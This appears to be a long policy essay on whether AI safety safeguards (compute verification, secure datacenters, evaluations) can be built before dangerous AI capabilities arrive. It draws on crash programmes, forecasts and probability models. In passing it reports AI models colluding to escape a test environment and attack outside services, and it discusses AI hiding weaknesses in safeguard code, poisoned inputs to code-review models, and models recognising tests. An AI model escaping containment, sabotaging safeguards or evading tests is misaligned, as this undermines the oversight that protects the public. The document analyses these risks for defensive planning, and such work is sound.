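The pandemic itself sped up the vaccine trials. A trial ends when enough participants have caught the disease, and COVID-19 was spreading so widely that results came quickly. States rarely cheat where researchers can watch, so developers of verification systems have no similar source of test cases and have to pay teams of attackers to try to defeat the systems.

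Much of the work was also finished before Warp Speed began. Moderna's vaccine went from a genetic sequence to its first human volunteer in 63 days, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. The volunteer received it on 16 March, two months before the government announced Warp Speed. In the interview *Erica Ollmann Saphire*, the immunologist credits about 20 years of earlier research on coronaviruses and on how to package mRNA, the molecule the vaccine uses. The crisis plan takes Warp Speed as its model, yet it would mostly postpone advanced verification research, which resembles the early research on mRNA.

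Warp Speed's funding reduced the risk of failure as well as saving time. The programme backed six vaccines, and two had authorisation by January 2021. If each had an independent one-in-three chance of being authorised by then, the chance that at least one would be was 1 − (2/3)⁶, or about 91%. A government could back six designs for a chip monitor in the same way, but that wouldn't reduce the risk that a rival state refuses the consent it needs.

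Manufacturing was harder to speed up. One plant waited four to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually been ready to ship within a week. King (2024), in *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*, reports that contamination forced a Maryland plant to discard 75 million doses and stop production for months. King also reports that American priority orders contributed to a shortage of materials at an Indian manufacturer. Emergency priority gets one buyer supplies sooner but doesn't increase the total supply, so two urgent AI safeguards that need the same chip factory could delay each other.

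The companies that did best often copied equipment instead of enlarging it. Pfizer had no time to develop a bigger mixer for a key step, so it ran many small ones side by side. Moderna added identical production lines. This advantage of modularity, described earlier, should also apply to monitoring boxes once a working one exists.

### The Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb project also met its date, depending on the forecast used. The table compares each forecast with the date of the first test, 16 July 1945.

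| Forecast made | Expected date | Overrun |
|---|---|---|
| July 1941, by a British committee | About mid-1943 | 100% |
| June 1942, by President Roosevelt's science advisers | Early 1944 | About 85% |
| December 1942, when Roosevelt approved full-scale plants | First half of 1945 | About 2% |

The British forecast appears in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The baseline here is the estimate at the decision to build, so the fair comparison is with December 1942. The overrun was 2%, which is remarkable for something nobody had ever made. (In December the planners also promised enough material for six bombs by mid-1945, and the United States had exploded three by mid-August.) The expected date slipped by about two years in 17 months in the earlier forecasts, when the science was less settled.

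Money again paid for several methods at once. Roosevelt approved plants for two methods of separating uranium and another for making plutonium, an approach the British committee had dismissed. By 1944 all three were in trouble, according to Atomic Archive. The electromagnetic plant kept breaking down, the gaseous diffusion plant lacked a usable barrier, and the plutonium reactors were short of fuel. A programme that had chosen only one method could have finished much later.

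A verification system fails if the other side won't rely on it. The Manhattan Project did not have this problem, because an atomic bomb works whether or not the enemy trusts its designers.

### Crash programmes that failed

People remember Warp Speed and the Manhattan Project because they worked. Other governments and other years supply plenty of counterexamples.

| Programme | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
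| Soviet Moon landing, 1964 | Cosmonauts on the Moon in 1967 or 1968 | All four test launches of the rocket failed, and the government stopped the work in 1974 |
| US "war on cancer", 1971 | Supporters in Congress had hoped for a cure by 1976 | No general cure |
| US synthetic fuels, 1980 | The equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 | Congress abolished the programme in 1985, far short of the goal |
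| US AIDS vaccine, 1997 | A vaccine within ten years | No vaccine by 2007 |

These cases are hand-picked, so they can't give a failure rate, but they show how crash programmes can fail. Political support for synthetic fuels disappeared when oil prices fell. Support for AI safety infrastructure could fade in the same way if an AI scare passed, perhaps halfway through a four-year building programme.

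The Soviet engineers saved time and money by never test-firing the rocket's complete first stage on the ground. They found its faults in flight instead, and lost a rocket in each launch. Hostile testing is the obvious step to cut when a safeguard is behind schedule, but a government that cut it would discover the safeguard's weaknesses when an attacker exploited them.

The two medical programmes lacked knowledge that money couldn't quickly buy. In *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, Fauci, who led the US government's infectious disease institute, explains that when people's bodies can clear a virus, their immune response shows researchers what a vaccine has to produce. Most people recover from COVID-19 without treatment, but almost nobody clears HIV. By this standard, a shielded datacenter is a good candidate for a crash programme because engineers know how to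 build one, while a test that an AI model can't recognise as a test is a poor candidate.

COVID-19 vaccines offer a less biased sample, since researchers recorded the failures too. King counts 369 candidates in development within two years. By the end of 2021, 32 had authorisation in at least one country, but only five arrived early enough and in large enough numbers to greatly affect the pandemic. Many of the others had little money, so the six that Warp Speed backed are a better guide to what a crash programme can achieve. Two of the six were ready by January 2021. American regulators authorised a third in February 2021 and a fourth, from Novavax, in July 2022. They never authorised the other two, although AstraZeneca's became one of the most widely used vaccines elsewhere.

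Novavax had an effective vaccine and plenty of emergency money, but it had never brought a vaccine to market and had sold its only factory in 2019. Different factories then produced its main ingredient at different levels of purity. The start-ups now developing chip monitors may well have the same trouble when they have to make 100,000 identical units.

### What AI labour has done so far

AI workers are the newer half of the objection, and no earlier crash programme had them. The best evidence is in software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes translating Bun, a tool for running web software, from one programming language to another. The program had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. (Anthropic owns Bun, so it has an interest in the story.)

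GitHub similarly used AI to rewrite the software behind its Copilot agent. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, spent about $120,000 on AI, and thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two. If that guess is right, the work went three to seven times faster.

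Rewriting existing software suits AI unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do, and engineers can run both and compare the results. A treaty monitor has no old version to compare with. Comparing old and new programs also wouldn't reveal a weakness that an attacker has yet to discover.

Still, some safeguards need this sort of work. IFP suggests using AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of important open-source code by 2030 into Rust, a language that prevents several common kinds of security flaw. It also describes an experiment on an open problem in AI safety, in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers over a similar period of five to seven days.

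Ordinary scientific work has sped up much less. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who thought AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would make their work about 1.2 times as fast. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25% had a smaller one. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

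Verification could develop the same backlog. AI might produce fifty designs for a monitor in a month, but each needs a rack of chips to run on and skilled people to attack it. IFP already considers access to hardware a major bottleneck, with a single rack costing more than $3 million. Emergency funding could fix the hardware shortage quickly, since even a good test cluster would cost only tens of millions of dollars, but hiring large numbers of expert attackers would be harder.

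### Fixed and compressible work

A simple formula shows how much a speed-up can achieve:

new duration = fixed part + (compressible part ÷ speed-up)

The fixed part is work that takes the same time however many people or AI systems help. If a safeguard needs four years of work and AI can do 1.5 years of it ten times faster, the safeguard will take 2.5 + (1.5 ÷ 10), or 2.65 years. Making the AI a hundred times faster than people would save only another seven weeks. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

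Turning fixed work into compressible work helps more. If 3 of the 4 years were compressible, a tenfold speed-up would cut the total to 1.3 years. Choosing an external monitor instead of a redesigned chip makes more of the work compressible, because the project no longer has to wait for a chip factory.

The table gives a rough sorting of the work, with separate columns for AI labour and emergency powers because they help with different tasks.

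| Capacity | AI labour could shorten | Money and emergency powers could shorten | Mostly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute verification | Monitoring software, chip design and simulation | Access to test racks, installation, a place in the factory's queue | Making the chips, winning a rival's consent |
| Secure datacenters | Hardening software, design documents, reviewing security records | Land, power and permits, construction, shielding | Making the chips, observing staff over time |
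| Evaluation regimes | Writing test tasks, running tests, analysing results | Hiring, computing power, a short law | Timing human experts on long tasks, discovering how to test a model that suspects a test |

Several of the entries under "fixed" are debatable. Berg and Ho note that very large power plants have historically taken about five years, but think a determined government could redirect generators already planned for other projects. Future AI systems might also make the discoveries that valid testing needs. Those discoveries might take only a week, but they are listed as "fixed" because nobody can schedule them.

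By this formula, a tool can be ready within the crisis plan's three months only if its fixed part takes less than three months. A project that would normally take a year could just fit if only two months were fixed and AI did the other ten months' work ten times faster. Software updates and some external devices might meet this condition, but redesigned chips cannot, because the factory alone takes months to make the first ones.

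The formula underestimates the total time when tasks run in parallel. The illustrative SL5 site described earlier takes 48 months, and its critical path begins with 36 months for new chips. Suppose half of that time is design work that AI can do ten times faster. The formula then gives a total of 32 months. But the building would still not be ready until month 33, and installation and hostile testing take another 12 months, so the site would open in month 45. The chips would be ready 16 months sooner, but the site would open only three months sooner. Saving more time would also require faster construction, which takes land, permits and crews.

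Overruns in the fixed part of the work can also cancel the time AI saves. In the four-year example, AI saves 1.35 years. If the 2.5 years of fixed work took 50% longer than planned, that would add back 1.25 years.

### Whether anyone would trust safeguards built by AI

A safeguard can be ready early and still go unused if people distrust its builder. A rival government might suspect that the other side told its AI to hide a weakness in the code. People who worry about AI itself might suspect that the AI did so without being told to. They have some grounds for concern, since IFP describes a July 2026 incident in which unreleased OpenAI models worked together to escape a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services.

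Thiergart and colleagues also warn of a third possibility, that an outside attacker such as a hostile state could corrupt the AI by planting text or code designed to mislead models that review software for security flaws. Their draft requires all code to pass testing before it runs close to the model's weights, and forbids programmers from writing code interactively there. AI can write this code faster, but the code still can't run there until it passes the tests.

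Reviewing the code would use up only part of the time saved. If a careful reviewer covers 200 lines an hour (an illustrative rate), ten reviewers could read a program the size of Bun in just under seven weeks. Two governments could do this at the same time, and a monitor should need much less code than Bun. Deliberate sabotage is harder to detect, because a skilled saboteur can make a weakness look like an ordinary mistake or spread it across several harmless-looking parts. Nobody knows how long reviewers would need to rule it out.

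Mathematical proof could get around some of this. If AI writes a program together with a proof that it behaves as specified, each government can check the proof with its own simple software, without trusting the AI that wrote it. Checking could then be nearly as fast as writing. But people still have to agree on the specification, which might leave out a form of cheating. The proof also doesn't show that the physical chip matches the design.

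For those gaps, IFP proposes a contest in which teams would run real AI work on small clusters under mock agreements, and could win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. AI could speed up both the attacks and the repairs, but each government would still have to decide when it had seen enough failed attacks to rely on the system. The nuclear test treaty described earlier did not take effect until two years after its successful joint experiment.

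## Safety timelines against capability timelines

A crash programme that cuts a safeguard's lead time from six years to three is still too slow if the danger arrives in two. Premise 4 of the argument was that capability timelines slip less than infrastructure timelines, and the conclusion was that safeguards will tend not to be ready by the time they are needed. Both depend on when AI capabilities are expected to arrive, and forecasts at the end of 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century.

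### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

The earliest forecasts rely on two measurements by METR. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that the time horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models have reached 27 hours. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, so by November 2027 a model could manage tasks that take a skilled person nearly seven working weeks.

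The other measurement is from METR's October assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself causes about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave it less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term roughly means an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

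Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments don't intervene.

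The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), but it was asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is a very high bar, since slow progress in a single profession can delay the date. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's latest measurements.

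Most forecasters are less certain than a single date suggests. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, had an 80% interval of one to 25 years for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier. Ord's own interval, for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, is three to 100 years.

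| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Superintelligence, without intervention | 2030 |
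| METR's simple model, as IFP reports it | Over 99% of AI research tasks automated | 2032 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world | Median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals in every non-physical occupation | Median 2047 (superforecasters) or 2050 (experts), if this century |

There are good reasons to doubt the earliest dates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. At one doubling every 3.6 months, though, a factor of 33 is a lag of only 18 months. The lag could be longer, because Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October.

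Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the speed-up in AI capabilities may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress after that. AI research could therefore be automated in 2027 and superintelligence still arrive later.

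### A need date for each safeguard

Each safeguard has its own need date, because each protects against a different event.

A company must secure its weights before it trains a model that a hostile state badly wants, because better security later can't recover a stolen copy. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably copy its training methods and possibly its weights. Their forecast implies that SL5 is needed by 2027 at the latest, a year or two before the Task Force's target. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates imply that it won't be needed until almost twenty years after that target.

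Companies already need controls on the AI agents they run internally. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IFP notes that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less serious incidents.

Evaluations have a new deadline with every important model. Missing one does not make the regime fail, but it means people are using a model that has not been tested.

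Compute verification will be needed when two governments want a deal enough to sign one. That depends on politics, and could happen before any of the milestones in the table, or never. If the United States slowed down first and then negotiated, verification would have to work before China caught up.

### Which way the forecasts have erred

People who worry about these dates often say that AI arrives earlier than expected and safety infrastructure later. The best recent evidence that AI arrives early is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scores 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

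Some forecasts of AI progress were far too slow. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, and most correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far.

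Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic, and that a good rule was to expect whatever they predicted within six months to take six to 18 months. That is an overrun of zero to 200%.

Progress also fell behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised the figure to about 75%. A project that moves at 65% of its planned pace takes 54% longer than planned, almost exactly the average delay of the 1,471 IT projects described earlier. At 75%, it takes 33% longer.

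The errors depend on who is forecasting at least as much as on what they are forecasting. Outsiders expected AI to arrive later than it did, while both its builders and people who wrote out the steps in detail expected it earlier. Similarly, people in the student experiments were too optimistic about their own work and too pessimistic about other people's. The claim that forecasts of AI and infrastructure err in opposite directions rests mostly on comparing outsiders' forecasts of AI with insiders' forecasts of infrastructure, which isn't a fair comparison.

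The evidence for early AI is also narrow. All of these forecasts cover the same short period, and many depended on whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Todd gives this as a major reason for the misses in Todd's own forecasts. Forecasters who misjudged the trend made the same error, so counting more of them adds little evidence. Over a longer period the record is mixed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrongly predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

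Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March she thought this prediction was much too conservative. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original prediction, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

Some timeline revisions come from changes in judgment as well as new data. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that Kokotajlo's date for automated coding moved about a year and a half earlier, partly because Kokotajlo lowered the required time horizon from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

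### Late chips and late datacenters

Capability also depends on large projects, and these run late too. In January 2022 Intel announced two chip factories in Ohio that would start production in 2025. Three years later it delayed the first one to 2030 or 2031, at least doubling the planned time. A design flaw delayed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2024, and even the Stargate campus in Texas, one of the fastest large datacenter projects, was running slightly behind its builder's forecast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that slower growth in training compute and research staff would slow progress.

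Taken alone, this is a strong objection to premise 4. But a late factory doesn't delay AI capability by the same amount. While Blackwell was late, AI companies kept training models on older chips and improving their methods. If one company's datacenter is late, a competitor may reach the capability first. A safeguard often has no such substitute, because it only works if all its parts are in place.

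Suppose three companies are each trying to build a dangerous capability, and each has a median of four years. If their times are independent and vary by a plausible amount, the *first* of them will succeed in a median of about 2.3 years. Now suppose a safeguard has three parts, each also with a median of four years but somewhat less uncertain. The *last* part will be ready in a median of about six. Nobody in this example is biased or behind schedule, and the safeguard is still almost four years later. (Forecasts of when AI will reach a capability usually mean the first company to do so, so they already include this effect.)

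The example is exaggerated, because AI companies share many suppliers. A war that stopped chip production in Taiwan would delay all of them at once.

AI can also offset delays in its own development by speeding up research. Lifland and Kokotajlo had left this effect out of their February warning about slower growth. By November, on METR's figures, AI's acceleration of progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* forecast, even though the scenario's other measures had run behind for most of the period. AI may help to build safeguards faster too, but most safeguards involve more work that AI can't speed up than capability projects do. Premise 4 therefore holds in a weaker form. Capability projects slip like any others, but the slips delay capability less.

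### The chance that the safeguard comes first

A simple model turns these dates into a probability. Suppose the time until a safeguard works and the time until the dangerous capability arrives both follow lognormal curves and are independent. Then:

chance that the safeguard comes first = Φ((ln mC − ln mS) ÷ √(sS² + sC²))

Here mS and mC are the median times for the safeguard and the capability, and sS and sC are their spreads, measured as the standard deviations of the logarithms of the times. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. The formula works because the safeguard comes first exactly when the logarithm of its time is smaller, and the difference between two independent normal variables is also normal.

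In this illustrative example, the safeguard and the capability both have a median of four years, with spreads of 0.5 for the safeguard and 0.7 for the capability. The 80% interval is 2.1 to 7.6 years for the safeguard and 1.6 to 9.8 years for the capability. Since the medians are equal, the chance that the safeguard comes first is 50%.

If the safeguard overruns by 40%, its median rises from 4 years to 5.6. The numerator is then ln 4 − ln 5.6, or −0.336, and the denominator is √(0.25 + 0.49), or 0.860. Their ratio is −0.391, and Φ(−0.391) is about 0.35, so the overrun lowers the probability that the safeguard is ready before the capability from 50% to about 35%.

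The cost is different for other capability dates:

| Median time to the capability | Chance with a 4-year safeguard | Chance after a 40% overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (end of 2027) | 5% | 2% |
| 4 years (end of 2030) | 50% | 35% |
| 12 years (end of 2038) | 90% | 81% |
| 23 years (end of 2049) | 98% | 95% |

With these spreads, a 40% overrun lowers the chance that a four-year safeguard will be ready in time by at most 16 points, while moving from the earliest capability date to the latest changes that chance by more than 90 points. The capability forecast therefore matters more than the overrun. Overruns matter most when the two medians are close, which is consistent with the earlier argument about slack.

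The formula assumes that the safeguard is needed on the date the capability arrives. If it has to work a year earlier, for example because a company must secure its weights before training begins, the median time until it is needed falls from four years to three, and the 35% drops to about 23%.

Greater uncertainty moves the chance closer to 50%. The intervals Ord reports for his own forecast and Kokotajlo's correspond to spreads of about 1.3, nearly twice the 0.7 used here. Using a spread of 1.3 for the capability timeline raises the chance from 35% to 40%, because AI is then more likely to take decades.

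Whether a fatter tail hurts depends on whether it adds early or late finishes. Doubling the safeguard's spread to 1.0 raises the chance that it is ready in time from 35% to 39%, because more variable results help a project that is likely to lose. But this assumes that very early finishes also become more common, and a chip factory can't be finished in a quarter of the usual time. It is more realistic to stretch only the late half of the curve. With both medians back at four years, stretching that half to a spread of 1.0 lowers the chance from 50% to about 45%, and the slowest tenth of outcomes starts at 14 years instead of 7.6. So a fatter tail of delays may barely change the odds of being late, but it can leave the world unprotected for much longer.

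The two dates are probably not independent either. If their logarithms have a correlation r, the formula becomes:

chance that the safeguard comes first = Φ((ln mC − ln mS) ÷ √(sS² + sC² − 2 × r × sS × sC))

A positive correlation means that both tend to come early or late together, as they would if better AI sped up both or a chip shortage delayed both. This makes whichever is more likely to come first even more likely to do so. With r at 0.5, the 35% falls to about 30%, and the 81% in the table rises to 89%. A negative correlation has the opposite effect, and an r of −0.5 would raise the 35% to 37%. This could happen if a frightening incident led governments to both fund safeguards and restrict AI research. If the medians are equal, correlation makes no difference.

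### Starting before the need is certain

The most direct response is to start early. In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI now and decide later whether to use it, because institutions take a long time to build. They expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost and innovation to be hardly affected.

In the illustrative case, waiting two years would move the safeguard's median from 5.6 years to 7.6 and cut its chance of being in time from 35% to 23%. These figures allow a rough test of the main argument against starting early, that engineers may build the wrong thing. Even if waiting guaranteed the right design, starting now would be better as long as the chance of a useless design was below about a third.

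That condition is easy to meet for a shielded building and harder for a chip monitor. Ord notes that there were no large language models nine years ago, and that the leading companies and core technologies may have changed again by 2035. If they have, a monitor built to recognise today's training runs might miss the later ones. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a related argument, that safety work may be most useful just before the dangerous system exists. This is a fair point about tests, which become outdated, but a room that takes two years to build has to be started earlier.

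An early start can also waste money. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that money and staff can grow before they are used. It reports that the effective altruism movement, which funds much of this field, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, resources would be 1.6 to 3 times as large after five years. But a bigger budget in 2032 can't buy a chip whose design had to start in 2027. Forethought finds that people who can work on the problem now should probably focus on shorter timelines, while funders may do more good by focusing on somewhat longer ones.

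Misuse is a more serious objection than waste. A government that can switch off any AI chip could use that power against a company that displeased it, or against a foreign customer in a trade dispute. Because a new power can also make a good transition to advanced AI less likely, Winter and Bullock are too generous when they suggest that almost anything that slightly improves the odds will be worth its cost. IFP is more careful. It recommends early measures only if they would have low costs or clear benefits even if the risks turned out to be small, and don't create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

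Test racks and better security for model weights are fairly easy to justify in advance, because they would also help against ordinary spies and faulty products. IFP recommends a weight-security prototype in a government facility, and at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the American testing institute. An off-switch in every chip is much harder to justify in advance. Governments could fund the research and leave the legal power to use the switch to a later vote, although they would be tempted to use a finished one.

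### Modules and weaker safeguards

Safety infrastructure built in repeatable modules can be useful before it is finished, which matters if the capability arrives first. A single large system that is 70% complete may provide no protection, but if engineers have fitted identical monitors to seven of ten datacenters, those seven can already be inspected, and crews can finish the others quickly. However, identical monitors would share any flaw, so an attacker who learned to defeat one could defeat them all. A government could use two competing designs to limit this risk, but would lose some of the savings from repetition.

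Deploying a weaker safeguard first brings a more certain gain. Suppose a cruder version has a median arrival time of one year and gives 40% of the full version's protection. It has about a 95% chance of arriving before a capability with a median of four years, so on its own it would provide 38% of full protection on average (0.95 × 0.4), slightly more than the 35% from the full safeguard alone. Building both would provide about 59%, assuming the crude version always arrives first and the full one then replaces it.

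However, the two projects may compete for people. With only 50 to 100 specialists in compute verification, every engineer who improves the crude version is unavailable for the full one. Officials may also come to trust a weak safeguard too much, or stop funding its replacement.

A limit on computing power is a crude rule that could work soon. Amodei has proposed letting the government block models that present an unacceptable risk, which requires someone to judge the risk. The forecaster Eli Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. His reason, given in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), is that disputes over what to block are unavoidable in the present state of risk assessment. A cap would restrict harmless research as well, but officials could enforce one without first inventing a test that a model watching for tests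 can't recognise.

### Slowing capabilities down

The remaining response is to delay the date by which the infrastructure is needed. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. Reece (2026) quotes the letter's central idea, that society may need "the option to buy time" to address risks and strengthen security and oversight.

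IFP examined the claims in the open letter from frontier lab employees and found some empirical support for the view that companies are getting close to automating their research. The evidence that this would be dangerous, and that pacing is the right response, was more qualitative. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz argues that without groundwork, governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

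Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Anthropic's six-week training delay, described earlier, followed in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

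Lifland's modelling suggests that it will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect can be this small even though six weeks is a large part of one company's lead, because the company's other research continues, and so does that of its competitors.

Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay fully automated AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the model from Lifland's group and find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence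 by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates are not independent because both use the same model, which recently underestimated how fast AI was accelerating research.

Four more months would raise the 35% in the illustrative case to only about 38%. Capabilities would have to arrive 1.6 years later to cancel the whole 40% overrun. That is within the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing could provide, but he also says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States alone slowed for 1.6 years, it would probably lose its lead before the safeguard was ready.

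A domestic slowdown could begin soon. AI Futures argues that the American government could already require companies to pace their work, and that the rules would take little time to set up. A slowdown longer than the American lead would require China to slow down too, and each side would want to verify that the other was complying. Delays in developing verification are therefore the main obstacle to a long slowdown, as well as a reason to slow down.

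Amodei and Lifland disagree about what to do in that position. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. He believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. One such deal is Plan A, which, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), would also spread power among more companies and countries and force AI companies to be more open. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.
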